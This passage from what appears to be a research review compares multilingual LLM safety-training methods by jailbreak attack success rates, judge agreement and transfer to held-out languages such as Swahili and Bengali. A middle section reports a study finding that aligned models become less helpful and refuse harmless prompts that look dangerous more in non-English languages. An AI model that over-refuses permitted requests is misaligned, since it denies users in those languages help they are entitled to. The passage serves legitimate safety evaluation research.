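| MPO | 9.08 | 5.28 | 5.91 | 4.38 | 2.38 | 4.65 |
| SDRRL | 9.12 | 4.61 | 4.60 | 7.70 | 3.10 | 6.10 |
| Off-policy MSD | 6.54 | 4.81 | 3.90 | 1.22 | 1.15 | 3.00 |
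| On-policy MSD | 7.62 | 4.21 | 4.50 | 1.78 | 1.67 | 2.20 |

All three judges agree that MSD made both models much safer, but the smaller differences depend on the judge. On Llama-3, MPO beats rDPO with GPT-4o as the judge but loses to it with the other two. On Qwen-3, on-policy MSD leads SDRRL by 1.5 points with GPT-4o but by only 0.1 with GLM-5.2, and GPT-5.5 rates SDRRL slightly safer than off-policy MSD.

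The researchers also compared the judges' labels answer by answer, treating unsafe and invalid as one category. All three judges labeled about 275,000 answers and agreed on 87%. They disagreed on the other 13%, which is higher than the ASR of most trained models in the table.

Human checks leave GPT-4o's accuracy on low-resource languages uncertain. Five people checked 1,956 answers from MSD-trained models and agreed with GPT-4o more than 97% of the time, but they read English machine translations, which can make broken Swahili look more coherent than it is or garble a clear refusal.

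### How hard the held-out languages were

A low ASR in a held-out language is weak evidence of transfer if the model was already safe in that language before training. The next table lists the held-out languages in three papers and shows which of those languages had an ASR above 20% on MultiJail before training. The averages, in percent, cover only held-out languages, and the MSD figures are for on-policy training.

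| Method and model | Held-out languages | Started above 20% | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSD, Llama-3-8B | Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Javanese, Swahili | Italian, Javanese, Swahili | 28.9 | 2.5 |
| MSD, Qwen2.5-7B | same six | Swahili | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| MLC, Qwen2.5-7B | Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Javanese | none | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| MLC, Gemma-2-9B | same five | none | 4.1 | 0.4 |
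| LASA, Llama-3.1-8B | Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Thai, Javanese, Bengali, Swahili | Bengali, Swahili | 21.0 | 2.3 |
| LASA, Qwen2.5-7B | same seven | Bengali, Swahili | 16.1 | 3.4 |

Zhao and colleagues trained MPO on every language in their MultiJail and AdvBench-X tests, so the best evidence on how it transfers to held-out languages comes from re-runs in papers on competing methods. In the neuron and pathway studies, the hardest reported case is Bengali on Llama-3.1, where the ASR fell from at least 65% to 15.23%.

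The evidence that safety training transfers to held-out languages where models are unsafe therefore comes mainly from Swahili and Bengali, and many of the Swahili failures were invalid answers. None of the tests in the table covers Yoruba, Igbo or Amharic, where models have much more trouble recognizing or refusing harmful requests.

In the MSD paper's tests on Llama-3, plain DPO training in four languages cut the average ASR in the six held-out languages from 28.9% to 11.9%, about as much as MPO did. DPO did far better than MPO or SDRRL in Javanese but far worse in Swahili. Results from a single held-out language can be misleading. ORPO, for example, reduced the Javanese ASR from 39.37% to 1.27%, lower than MSD did, but raised the Swahili ASR from 69.52% to 77.46%.

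### What the missing over-refusal tests could hide

A method can also lower the ASR by making a model less helpful in the target language. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this cost for ordinary safety alignment. They compared four aligned models with 27 to 72 billion parameters with versions whose refusal direction had been removed. Both versions answered harmless prompts that look dangerous, and GPT-5-mini chose the more helpful answer. For each language $L$, the cost is the share of comparisons that the unaligned version wins:

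$$\text{Cost}_L = P(M_{\text{unaligned}} \succ M_{\text{aligned}} \mid L) \qquad \text{MSC}_L = \text{Cost}_L - \text{Cost}_{\text{English}}$$

The marginal safety cost (MSC) of a language is the unaligned version's win rate against the aligned version in that language, minus its win rate in English. If the unaligned version won 45% of comparisons in Korean and 35% in English, Korean's MSC would be 10 points. Comparing two versions of the same model helps separate the effect of alignment from the effect of the model's weaker command of a language.

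The researchers used 300 prompts per language in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Alignment reduced helpfulness more in most of the other languages than in English, and in many cases it also did less to reduce harmful answers there. In Chinese, alignment improved safety nearly as much as in English, but it still reduced helpfulness more in most models. Qwen3-32B lost little helpfulness in some languages only because its safety training had little effect there.

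Counting refusals would have missed much of this loss in usefulness. Refusals explained most of the loss on the benchmark closest to the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. On the other two, the aligned and unaligned versions refused about equally often in most settings, but the aligned answers were often less useful. When both versions complied, the most common reason for preferring one answer was that it gave more practical or complete information.

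Yoon and colleagues did not test the anchored methods or include Swahili or Bengali. Removing the refusal direction may also work differently across languages, although they checked whether it damaged general ability more in some languages than in English. Their results still suggest that anchored methods need the same kind of test, because a method could copy English refusals into other languages without copying English helpfulness.

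Few of the method papers include a basic check for over-refusal. The MPO, MSD, MLC and LASA papers give no refusal rates for harmless prompts that look dangerous, although the MSD paper mentions such tests. *Who Bridges Safety?* and Abu Shairah and colleagues tested harmless prompts only in English. Aziz and colleagues tested them in low-resource languages, but used only everyday instructions.

### What each method needs

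The methods also differ in the data and computing they require:

| Method | Text needed in the target language | Training | Needed when the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPO | translated prompts, refusals and harmful answers | yes | nothing extra |
| SDRRL | translated prompts and the model's own translated answers | yes | nothing extra |
| MSD | translated prompts | yes, with new responses from the model | nothing extra |
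| MLC | translated prompts | yes, with English preference pairs | nothing extra |
| LASA | none for held-out languages; translated prompts and answers for the others | yes, for the model and a classifier | classifier and notice |
| Shared neurons or pathways | none for held-out languages; translated prompts and refusals for the others | yes, about 0.5% of the weights | nothing extra |
| Sparse Weight Editing | translated prompts | no, a formula | nothing extra |
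| Steering with the English direction | none | no | access to hidden states |
| Layer swapping | instruction data for a language expert | yes, for both experts | nothing extra |

MSD and MLC have similar requirements for the target language, but MLC also needs safe and unsafe responses in English. MSD uses extra computation instead of these responses, so it took two to three times as long as SFT to make one pass through its data, and it used about as much memory as DPO. Qin and colleagues' estimate of zero data cost covers only the responses. Developers still have to obtain and translate the prompts, which may be the hardest part in a low-resource language.

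Every method in the table requires access to a model's weights or hidden states, so people who use a commercial model through its API can't apply them. They could use Self-Defense, a baseline in the MSD paper in which the model checks its own answer for harm. On Llama-3, this lowered the ASR in Swahili from 69.52% to 14.29%, but raised it in Thai from 10.79% to 42.54% and in English from 2.54% to 14.60%. It slightly raised the average ASR on Qwen-3 and Llama-2.
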